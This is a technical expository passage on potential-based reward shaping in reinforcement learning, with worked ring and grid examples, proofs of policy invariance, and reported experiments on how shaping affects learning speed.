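Johnson's algorithm instead gives each vertex v a potential h(v) and changes the weight of each edge from u to v as follows:

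new weight = w(u, v) + h(u) − h(v).

The potentials in the middle of a path cancel, so every path from u to v changes by the same amount, h(u) − h(v), and the shortest path is still the shortest. *Johnson's Algorithm*, a course handout from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, calls two sets of weights related in this way "equivalent". A reward is a negative weight, so Johnson's change amounts to adding a reward of h(v) − h(u) on each edge from u to v, which is undiscounted potential-based shaping with h as the potential.

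To choose h, the algorithm adds an extra vertex with a weight-0 edge to every other vertex, and sets h(v) to the length of the shortest path from the extra vertex to v. The slower Bellman–Ford algorithm can calculate these lengths even when some weights are negative. The shortest path to v can't be longer than the shortest path to u followed by the edge from u to v, so h(v) ≤ h(u) + w(u, v), and no new weight is negative. In UNLV's example, with seven vertices and nine edges, potentials between −3 and 0 are enough.

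The algorithm then runs Dijkstra's method from each vertex and recovers each original distance by subtracting h(u) − h(v). For n vertices and m edges, Demaine and colleagues give a total time of order n² log n + nm. Running Bellman–Ford from every vertex would take order n²m.

The method fails only if the graph contains a cycle whose weights sum to a negative number. Adding differences in potential doesn't change the sum around any cycle, so such a cycle would have at least one negative edge whatever potentials we chose. Johnson's algorithm detects this case during the Bellman–Ford stage and stops.

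## What replaces the zero-sum rule when future rewards are discounted?

With discounting, the value of a lap depends on where it starts. In the ring, the bonuses of 1, 1 and −2 sum to zero without discounting. With γ = 0.9, a lap from A receives the two positive bonuses first and the −2 last, so it is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = 0.28. A lap from C receives the −2 first, so it is worth −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = −0.29.

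The 1999 theorem uses a different formula for discounted tasks:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

With discounting, the shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential function and γ is the discount factor. The discounted sum of these rewards around a cycle usually isn't zero, but the discounted sum over an endless trajectory depends only on the starting state.

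### The total along a path

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, each step of delay adds one factor of γ, so the shaping rewards total

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials still cancel, because both copies of each one carry the same power of γ. This is the telescoping identity.

A cycle of n steps starts and ends in the same state s, so the discounted sum of its shaping rewards is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s). On an endless trajectory, the sum approaches −Φ(s₀), because γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

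Suppose that in the ring, γ = 0.9 and the potentials are 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for G. The shaping rewards are 0.9 for A to B, 0.8 for B to C, −2 for C to A, and −2 for the exit.

| Start | One lap | Laps forever |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.271 | −1 |
| C | −0.542 | −2 |

From C, the agent's discounted shaping rewards total −2 whether it leaves now, later or never. Leaving immediately gives a shaping reward of −2. Making one lap and then leaving gives −0.542 + 0.729 × (−2), which is also −2, so the negative reward for the lap doesn't make going round worse than leaving.

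Bahrpeyma points out that potential-based shaping guarantees only that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. This is weaker than the claim in some accounts that a cycle generates no shaping reward.

A lap can have a positive sum. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which gives −3, −2 and −1 for A, B and C, and 0 for G. A lap from C then earns +0.271, and endless laps earn a total of +1. But leaving from C also earns +1, and the agent gets it immediately. So in a discounted task, a positive cycle sum does not by itself mean that the shaping reward is faulty.

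### The rule for cycles

Repeating any cycle through s forever is worth −Φ(s), whichever cycle it is. This gives a rule that doesn't mention the potential: for each state s, every cycle through s must be worth the same when the agent repeats it forever. If a cycle of n steps has a discounted sum of D, counted from s, then repeating it forever is worth

D + γⁿD + γ²ⁿD + … = D/(1 − γⁿ).

Suppose the ring also has a move from B straight back to A. That move's shaping reward is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, so the discounted sum for the short loop from B to A and back is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19. For a full lap from B, it is −0.271. The sums differ because the loops have different lengths, but −0.19/(1 − 0.81) and −0.271/(1 − 0.729) both equal −1.

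The converse also holds if every transition lies on a cycle. Suppose F satisfies the rule, and let W(s) be the value of repeating any cycle through s forever. Take a transition from s to s' on a cycle of n steps. Write F for its shaping reward and y for the discounted sum of the other n − 1 steps, counted from s'. Writing the cycle's sum first from s and then from s' gives

(1 − γⁿ)W(s) = F + γy,

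(1 − γⁿ)W(s') = y + γⁿ⁻¹F.

Multiply the second equation by γ and subtract it from the first. The terms in y cancel, and F − γⁿF remains on the right. Dividing by 1 − γⁿ gives

F = W(s) − γW(s').

With Φ = −W, this is F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so F has the potential form. The right-hand side doesn't contain the action, so F doesn't depend on it.

This also determines the potential uniquely, because Φ(s) has to be −W(s). Without discounting, a designer can add any constant to Φ and get the same F. Jenner and colleagues prove uniqueness differently. If two potentials produce the same F, their difference Ψ satisfies Ψ(s) = γΨ(s') on every transition. Around a loop of k steps, this gives Ψ(s) = γᵏΨ(s), which is only possible if Ψ(s) = 0.

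### Leaving out the γ

If a designer mistakenly uses Φ(s') − Φ(s) in a discounted task, the undiscounted sum of the shaping rewards around every cycle is still zero, but the rewards can change the best policy. This happens in the ring if the reward for reaching G is only 0.5.

| Choice at C | No shaping | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Φ(s') − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Never leave | 0 | −2 | −1.07 |

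The last figure is −0.29/(1 − 0.729), the value of repeating the lap from C forever. The correct formula lowers the value of both choices by 2, so leaving is still better by 0.5. Without the γ, circling is better than leaving. In this ring, omitting the γ changes the best policy whenever the goal is worth less than about 0.93. If the goal is worth 5, leaving is worth 3 and is still the better choice.

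The two formulas differ by

[Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] = (1 − γ)Φ(s').

Leaving out γ gives the agent an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s') every time it arrives in a state s'. In the ring, this is 0.1 at B and 0.2 at C on every lap, and nothing at G. The agent gains by staying among states with high potentials.

A similar error occurs whenever the shaping reward uses a different discount factor from the agent's. If the designer uses γ₁ and the agent uses γ₂, the extra reward is (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'), so even a small mismatch can be serious when the potentials are large. With γ₁ = 0.91, γ₂ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 10 and 20, the agent in the ring again prefers circling to a goal worth 0.5.

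This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policies, so optimal behaviour can't reveal whether a reward function includes it. A method that assumes the wrong discount factor may therefore infer a reward that includes shaping with the wrong γ, and such shaping can change the optimal policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that every behavioural model insensitive to potential-based shaping has this problem, but says that similar discount factors will presumably give similar results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found, however, that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

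### Discounting as a risk of stopping

The γ makes more sense if we again treat discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that each move ends the episode. We then give the state where the episode ends a potential of 0 and use the undiscounted rule that F is the change in potential.

When the agent moves from s towards s', it arrives with probability γ, and its potential changes by Φ(s') − Φ(s). With probability 1 − γ the episode ends, and its potential drops from Φ(s) to 0. The expected change is

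γ[Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)[0 − Φ(s)] = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This also explains the cycle sums. An agent that starts a lap at B, where the potential is 1, returns to B with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Otherwise the episode ends at a potential of 0. The expected change in potential is therefore 0.729 − 1 = −0.271. If the agent keeps circling, the episode is certain to end eventually, so the agent loses all the potential it started with.

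If the designer leaves γ out of the shaping reward, an agent that stops on its way to s' keeps the potential Φ(s'). It stops with probability 1 − γ on each move, so it gains an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s') per move on average.

### A constant bonus

Suppose the designer gives the agent the same bonus, c, for every move. Without discounting, a cycle of n steps adds nc to the return, which violates the zero-sum rule. With discounting, the bonuses on every endless trajectory sum to c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so they don't favour any policy. Skalse and Abate show that this is potential-based shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, which is −10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9.

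But the agent must keep receiving the bonus after it reaches the goal. If the bonus stops at G, leaving C for a goal worth 5 yields 5 + 1 = 6, while circling forever yields 10.

Adding a constant k to the potential adds −(1 − γ)k to every shaping reward. In theory, this does not change which policies are best, but it can affect how well an agent learns. According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such a shift measurably improved potential-based shaping for agents that learn with neural networks.

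### Average reward per step

For tasks that never end, researchers often judge a policy by its average reward per step instead of its discounted return, partly because discounting can make an agent give up long-term benefits for short-term gains. The average reward is the limit, as T goes to infinity, of the expected total reward over T steps divided by T.

Under the average-reward criterion, the right formula is Φ(s') − Φ(s), without a γ. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) proves that it leaves every policy's average reward unchanged. Over T steps, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). This sum is bounded in a finite task, so dividing it by T gives a value that approaches zero as T grows.

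The condition on cycles is also looser than the zero-sum rule. If every state can be reached from every other, all cycles need only have the same mean reward per step, μ. Subtracting μ from every shaping reward then makes every cycle sum to zero, so

F(s, a, s') = μ + Φ(s') − Φ(s).

This F raises every policy's average by μ. *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Detrerminstic MDPs* (2013) similarly uses the fact that subtracting a constant from every reward lowers each cycle's average by that constant, so the best cycles stay the best.

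Without its exit but with the extra move from B back to A, the ring has two cycles, the full lap and the short loop between A and B. If the task's only reward is 0.2 for the move from B to A, the short loop is better, averaging 0.1 per step against 0. Bonuses of 1 for A to B and 1 for B to C add an average of 1/2 per step to the short loop and 2/3 to the full lap. The full lap is then better, at 0.67 per step against 0.6. A penalty of 0.5 for the move from C to A would bring both bonus averages to 1/2 and make the short loop the best choice again.

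As γ approaches 1, the discounted rule becomes the requirement that any two cycles through the same state have the same mean. The discounted rule requires the two cycles to have equal values of D/(1 − γⁿ), and multiplying both values by 1 − γ doesn't affect whether they are equal. In that limit, each product approaches the undiscounted sum around the cycle divided by n, which is the cycle's mean.

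Dai and Walter also found that shaping has a limited effect on one measure of how hard a task is to learn. Each step has a shortfall, which is the highest possible reward minus the reward received. For each pair of states, they take the smallest expected total shortfall in getting from one to the other. The measure is the largest of these totals, and it puts an upper limit on how much reward certain learning algorithms lose while they learn.

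Their example has two states that give rewards of 0.89 and 0.9 per step. In either state, one action stays put and the other switches with probability 0.05. Both actions give the same immediate reward, so the agent can't tell from it which one is better. A potential of 0.1 in the better state raises the reward for trying to enter it from 0.89 to 0.895 and lowers the reward for trying to leave it from 0.9 to 0.895. This reduces the largest travel cost from 2.2 to 2.1.

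Under certain conditions, including that the shaped rewards stay within the original limits, no potential can reduce this cost by more than half. Shaping lowers the cost of the trip from s to s' by Φ(s') − Φ(s) and raises the cost of the trip back by the same amount, so the round-trip cost stays the same, and the higher-cost direction accounts for at least half of it.

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, present their method as the first for shaping average rewards, although Dai and Walter had published their result a year earlier. The method turns advice written as a logical formula into a potential. For example, a designer may advise a cleaning robot to keep people in view, because litter tends to appear near them. Jiang and colleagues compared shaping with a method that forbids any action that breaks the advice.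 When the advice was good, forbidding worked at least as well as shaping. When it was flawed, only shaping, of the two methods, led agents to the best policy, and they learned it faster than agents with no advice.

### Conservative rewards

Like the zero-sum rule, the discounted cycle rule does not constrain the bonus for leaving the ring. The original bonuses were 1, 1 and 0 for the moves around the ring, and 0 for the exit. They satisfy the rule automatically because only one loop passes through each of A, B and C. With γ = 0.9, a lap from C is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so circling forever is worth 1.71/0.271 = 6.31, which is more than leaving for a goal worth 5.

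Jenner and colleagues use a condition that also covers exits. They call a reward function conservative if any two endless trajectories from the same state have the same discounted total. The term comes from physics, where the energy needed to move against a conservative force depends only on the start and end points. The ring's bonuses are not conservative because, from C, they total 6.31 for circling and 0 for leaving. They would be conservative if the exit also gave a bonus of 6.31.

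Jenner and colleagues call γΦ(s') − Φ(s) the discounted gradient of Φ. They prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the discounted gradients of bounded potentials. The telescoping identity gives one direction. For the other, define Φ(s) as minus the total of F along any endless trajectory from s. All such trajectories have the same total, so we can choose one that first moves to s' and then follows an endless trajectory from there. Hence

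−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'),

which rearranges to the potential form. This proof doesn't need any cycles. It only requires that every state has a way onward, and an absorbing state has one because the agent can stay there.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) similarly shows that two reward functions differ by potential-based shaping if their returns differ by the same constant on every possible trajectory from the task's starting states.

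The requirement that the potential be bounded matters when there are infinitely many states. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts at 0 on the number line and moves outward forever, in either the positive or the negative direction. Only one path leads to each number, so every reward function has the potential form. Suppose each positive step earns 1 and each negative step earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 10 in the positive direction and 0 in the negative direction, so this reward favours going in the positive direction. If Φ(0) = 0, the potential grows so fast on the positive side that γⁿΦ(n) approaches 10 instead of 0.

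### Curl

Comparing infinite trajectories is impractical, so Jenner and colleagues also define a local test. They call a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end a diamond. The curl of F on a diamond is the discounted total along one path minus the discounted total along the other. A conservative reward has zero curl on every diamond.

This test catches some errors that the cycle rules miss. The graph where u leads to w through either x or y has no cycles to check. But if each step through x has a reward of 1 and each step through y has a reward of −1, the curl with γ = 0.9 is 1.9 − (−1.9) = 3.8. The test can also catch a missing γ. If F = Φ(s') − Φ(s), the curl of this graph is (1 − γ)[Φ(x) − Φ(y)], which is zero only if x and y have equal potentials.

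Zero curl guarantees that F is conservative if the transition graph is "diamond-complete", meaning that any two transitions out of the same state can lead to a common state in one more step. The proof takes two infinite trajectories from the same state and fills the space between them with diamonds. The discounted curls of these diamonds add up to the difference between the trajectories' discounted totals of F, apart from a remainder at the far edge. After N steps, this remainder contains at most 2N rewards, each multiplied by γᴺ, so it vanishes as N grows.

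A graph is diamond-complete if the agent can undo every move in one step, because any two moves out of a state s can then be followed by moves back to s. A corridor of eight squares around a pillar is one example. Suppose each clockwise step earns 1 and each counterclockwise step earns −1. Without discounting, these rewards sum to zero on every closed walk shorter than eight steps. With γ = 0.9, going clockwise and back is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while going counterclockwise and back is worth −0.1. The curl is the difference between these values, 0.2, so two-step paths are enough to detect the problem.

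The ring, by contrast, is not diamond-complete, because an agent that has left for G can never meet one that has gone on to A. The ring's bonuses of 1, 1 and 0 therefore have zero curl, even though they are not conservative.

### Divergence

The last operation in this calculus is the divergence, which compares the rewards on the arrows out of a state with those on the arrows into it. If all states and transitions have equal weight, it is

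(div F)(s) = (sum of F on arrows out of s) − γ × (sum of F on arrows into s).

The even repair split the ring's bonuses into the gradient of a potential and a steady circulation of 2/3 per step, which has zero divergence when γ = 1. Discounting changes this split. With γ = 0.9, zero divergence in a ring without an exit requires each arrow's reward to be 0.9 times the reward on the arrow before it. After a full lap, each reward would have to equal 0.729 times itself, so all three must be zero. The bonuses of 1, 1 and 0 are then pure potential-based shaping. They can't do any harm in this ring, because the agent has no choices to make.

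Adding the exit, and the option of staying at G, gives the agent a choice. The bonuses now split as follows:

| Transition | Bonus | Potential part | Zero-divergence part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| C to A | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| C to G | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| G to G | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |

Starting from C, the potential part is worth 4.48 whether the agent circles forever or leaves. The zero-divergence part is worth 1.83 for circling and −4.48 for leaving. The difference, 6.31, is the entire advantage the original bonuses gave to circling. A designer could repair the bonuses by keeping only the potential part, provided the agent still receives 0.49 per step after it reaches the goal.

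Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also compare reward functions by replacing each with its smallest equivalent. They count rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping, by changes that leave each action's expected reward the same in every state, or by both. They then scale the two replacements to the same size and measure the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the original rewards rank all policies in the same order.

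*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different member of each set of equivalent rewards, called the normal form. This is the reward obtained by shaping a task with its own optimal values, Φ = V∗. The expected reward for each action is then Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), so the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less. In the ring with γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 5, every move earns 0 except the one from C back to A, which earns 3.645 − 5 = −1.355. Finding the normal form requires solving the task first, whereas the zero-divergence part depends only on the reward, the graph, its weights and γ.

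## Why is the potential form sufficient, and what does it not promise?

A shaping reward of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities and the task reward. Two short proofs show this, one from the returns and one from the Bellman equation. Neither proof establishes how fast an agent will learn, and in experiments potential-based shaping has sometimes slowed learning or stopped it.

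### Proof from the returns

Take a discount factor below 1 and a bounded potential. By the telescoping identity, the shaping rewards on any endless trajectory from s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀), so

return in M' = return in M − Φ(s₀).

The agent has no influence on Φ(s₀), because s₀ is where it starts. Every trajectory from s₀ shifts by the same amount, and so does every average over such trajectories. Writing V' for values in the shaped task, we get

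V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

for every policy π and every state s.

Random transitions make no difference because the identity holds for each trajectory separately, before any averaging. In the ring with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and 0 for G, suppose the exit at C sometimes jams and sends the agent back to B. If the exit works, the shaping reward is −2 and no more follow. If it jams, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, and the later shaping rewards from B add up to −1, or −0.9 after discounting. The total is −2 either way, so the probability of a jam doesn't affect it.

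The proof covers bad policies as well as optimal ones. With a goal worth 5 and an exit that always works, the values at C are:

| Policy at C | Original task | Shaped task |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 5 | 3 |
| Toss a fair coin on each visit | 3.93 | 1.93 |
| Never leave | 0 | −2 |

The gaps between the policies are the same in both columns so, as Klassen notes, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best value in the shaped task falls 0.1 short in the original. This is useful because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

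The ranking of policies holds only when they start from the same state. Shaping can reverse the order of two states. In the original ring, C is worth 5 and A is worth 4.05, but in the shaped ring C is worth 3 and A is still worth 4.05. If the starting state is random, every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, the average of Φ over the possible starts, so the ranking of policies still holds.

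The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of the state.

### Proof from the Bellman equation

The second proof, which Klassen's slides set out, starts from the Bellman equation for the original task:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q∗(s', a') ].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, Φ(s) can go inside the sum because the probabilities add up to 1. Then add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and subtract it again:

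Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s', a') − Φ(s')) ].

The subtracted Φ(s') can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a'. The first three terms in the brackets are now the shaped reward, R + F. So Q∗ − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal action values in the shaped task are

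Q'(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s).

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the same actions reach the maximum. The two tasks therefore have the same set of optimal policies, which is the strong form of policy invariance. In the ring:

| Move | Q∗ | Shaping reward | Q' |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4.05 | 0.9 | 4.05 |
| B to C | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| C to G (exit) | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| C to A (another lap) | 3.645 | −2 | 1.645 |

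For undiscounted tasks that meet the 1999 conditions, both proofs still work if the absorbing state has a potential of 0.

Neither proof requires the potential to be sensible. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, rely on this to use a language model's guesses about an agent's progress as the potential. They checked the theorem on a task with three states and four policies. One potential, with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward, changed the best policy's value from 0.9 to −5.05, but the same policy was still best.

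In their full method, however, the sum of shaping rewards can fail to telescope when the subgoal changes. The language model rates each state relative to a current subgoal, such as fetching a key. On the move that completes a subgoal, the shaping reward adds γ times the new state's score for the old subgoal. On the next move, it subtracts the same state's score for the new subgoal. If these scores are 1 and 0, the agent keeps a bonus of γ for each completed subgoal. The three-state check could not have detected this problem because it has no subgoals. Scoring the new state for the new subgoal on arrival would make the sum telescope again.

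### Why the potential must be bounded

With infinitely many states, the potential form alone isn't enough. In the number-line example of Jenner and colleagues, suppose again that γ = 0.9 and that shaping pays 1 for each positive step and nothing for each negative one. The potential is then 0 at zero and below, and

Φ(n) = 10 × (1/0.9ⁿ − 1)

for positive n. It is about 19 at n = 10 and about 376,000 at n = 100, growing as fast as the discount shrinks.

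If the task gives a reward of 0.5 for each negative step and nothing for a positive one, going in the negative direction is the best policy and is worth 5. In the shaped task it is still worth 5, but going in the positive direction is worth 10.

The Bellman proof fails at its last step. Subtracting Φ from the original task's values still solves the shaped task's Bellman equation, but the result is unbounded, and the true values are a different solution. At state 0, the subtraction gives the positive direction a value of 0, but its true shaped value is 10.

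The first proof requires only that γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero along every trajectory, which is a slightly weaker condition than boundedness. For example, a potential equal to the distance from 0 on the number line is unbounded, but with γ = 0.9 it is harmless because 0.9ⁿ × n still goes to zero. A designer can avoid checking this condition by restricting the potential to a fixed range, as Hounwanou and colleagues do by having the language model score states from 0 to 1.

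### From the best policy to the learning process

Whether shaping speeds up learning depends on the potential. Klassen gives the ideal case, Φ = V∗, the potential behind the normal form. Every state then has a shaped value of 0, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. The designer doesn't know V∗ but may be able to estimate it. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each attempt to move toward the goal therefore brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer on average, which suggests a potential of minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that potentials of this kind greatly improved training on grids.

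For harder tasks, Adamczyk and colleagues use the agent's current estimate of V∗, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. They prove that learning converges for positive constants below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Across 40 Atari games, however, the best median score came from a constant of about 2, far outside the range the proof covers. Khabibullaev and Dandekar read the results as mixed, with faster learning in some games and slower in others.

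Bahrpeyma reports that Laud and DeJong explained the benefit of shaping in 2003 by the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When shaping makes this horizon short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task. A more exact account of what shaping does exists for one standard family of algorithms.

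### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and corrects one entry after each move. If the agent takes action a in s, receives a reward r and lands in s', it adds

α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

to the entry, where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, they make exactly the same corrections.

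The proof is by induction. Suppose that the second learner's entries are still higher by Φ(s) in every state. Its next correction, apart from the factor α, is

r + γ max (Q(s', a') + Φ(s')) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s)),

where Q stands for the first learner's entries. Taking both potentials out of their brackets gives

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

which is the first learner's correction. So the tables still differ by Φ(s) afterwards. Here are the first three moves in the ring, with α = 0.5 and the first learner's table starting at 0:

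| Move | With shaping, starting at 0 | Without shaping, starting at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 → 0.45 | 0 → 0.45 |
| B to C | 0 → 0.4 | 1 → 1.4 |
| C to G (exit) | 0 → 1.5 | 2 → 3.5 |

The two learners also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between a state's entries. This is true of learners that always take the action with the highest entry, and of "ε-greedy" learners, which do the same except for a random action with a small probability ε. It is also true of learners that use the usual "softmax" rule, which gives actions with higher entries a higher probability. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other algorithms that learn by similar corrections. If such a learner uses a table, a designer can skip the shaping rewards and start the table at Φ instead.

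Wiewiora writes that almost all policies in use meet the equivalence's condition on how actions are chosen, while *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict. Each description is accurate for some learners. The equivalence holds exactly when the learner stores its values in a table and the potential is fixed, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others.

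### How starting values can trap a learner

Suppose C has two doors to the goal, a left door worth 1 and a right door worth 5. A Q-learner with α = 1 starts with both entries at 0, always takes the door with the higher entry, and happens to try the left one first. What it does next depends on the potential of C:

| Φ(C) | Shaped reward, left door | Shaped reward, right door | After trying the left door |
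|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 11 | 15 | 11 beats 0, so it stays with the left door |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 beats 0, so it stays with the left door |
| 10 | −9 | −5 | 0 beats −9, so it tries the right door and keeps it |

The right door is better by 4 in every row, as the theorem requires, but in the first two rows the learner never discovers this. A low potential corresponds to low starting values, so the first result exceeds them and the learner keeps its first choice. If the potential is high, the first result falls below the starting values and the learner tries something else.

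Random exploration removes this trap only slowly. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.05 tries the right door about once in 40 visits. If the better route requires five such unpromising choices in a row, the learner makes all five about once in 100 million attempts. Wiewiora cites a general result that, in tasks with a goal, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when the starting values are too low. With high starting values and deterministic transitions, it grows only polynomially.

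High starting values cause problems too, because the learner then has to try every action, including those the potential was supposed to rule out. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that starting values that are too low or too high can cancel the benefit of even a perfect potential. They used Φ = V∗ on a 25 × 25 grid, where the only task reward was for reaching the goal. When the table's values started at −1 or at 1, the agent did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, though its performance took many more steps to settle.

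### Shifting the potential by a constant

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. Suppose every entry starts at Q₀ and every ordinary move has a task reward of r. The first correction raises an entry only if r + F is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, this should happen exactly when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential adds b to the shaping reward for every ordinary move, and the choice

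b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

reduces the condition to F > 0, where F is the shaping reward before the shift.

We can interpret this formula using Wiewiora's result. If r = 0, the shift lowers the potential by Q₀, so the agent learns as if its Q-table had started at Φ instead of Q₀ + Φ.

Müller and Kudenko tested the formula with Q-learning on a grid, using γ = 0.95 and a potential that rose towards the goal. They used starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and averaged five runs for each setting. When only the goal gave a reward, the agents with the matching shift quickly learned the best route. None of the other combinations improved within 250,000 steps. For a starting value of 1, the matching shift changes the reward for each move by only 0.05.

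When every move gave a reward of −1 instead, again only one shift worked for each starting value, and it did not work in every run. The formula gives potentials of around −20 in this case, so the agent receives a large positive shaping reward when an episode ends, however it ends. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to a square where a time limit had once ended the episode.

They also tested neural networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs for each shift. In the first, the agent earned 1 per step for balancing a pole on a cart, and the potential rose as the pole became more upright. Agents learned faster and better with shifts of zero or below than with no shaping, but hardly learned with positive shifts. In the second, a car lost 1 per step until it rocked itself up a hill, and the potential was its speed. Agents solved this task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1,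 and the shift of 1, which cancels the penalty per step, gave the best policies.

Small improvements in the potential may also earn a negative shaping reward, and no constant can correct this. If the potential is positive and rises by δ, then γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s) is negative whenever δ is less than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s). Suppose a potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 moves across a 25 × 25 grid. With γ = 0.95, every forward move from a state with a potential above 0.4 earns a negative shaping reward, although the goal's task reward may outweigh it on the last move. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially. If the potential grows by a factor of 32 over the same 48 moves, each move raises it by 7.5%, more than the 5.3% needed to offset the discount.

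### Navigation with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same grids with a gap in a wall or in lava to test how the choice of potential affects an agent that has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. They trained the agent with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy directly. Each setting had ten runs of 3 million steps.

The experiment compared two potentials, each scaled to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher figure.

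| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential helped compared with no shaping, though the advantage was only just statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). In a separate check of five unshaped runs, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the lava, so its main difficulty was finding the gap. The shortest path leads through the gap, while the straight line may lead into the lava.

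Both potentials increased deaths early in training. With the larger view, 22% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line one. Lava has a potential of 0 because it ends the episode. Under the straight-line potential, a step into lava halfway to the goal has a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal has about 0.12. Dying and succeeding bring the same discounted shaping total over a whole episode, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training can still be drawn to the immediate reward.

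In the wall task, the agent already learned well without shaping, so shaping could add little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning, and 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. The agents in those runs went round in loops until time ran out, even though potential-based shaping is supposed to leave them nothing to gain by looping.

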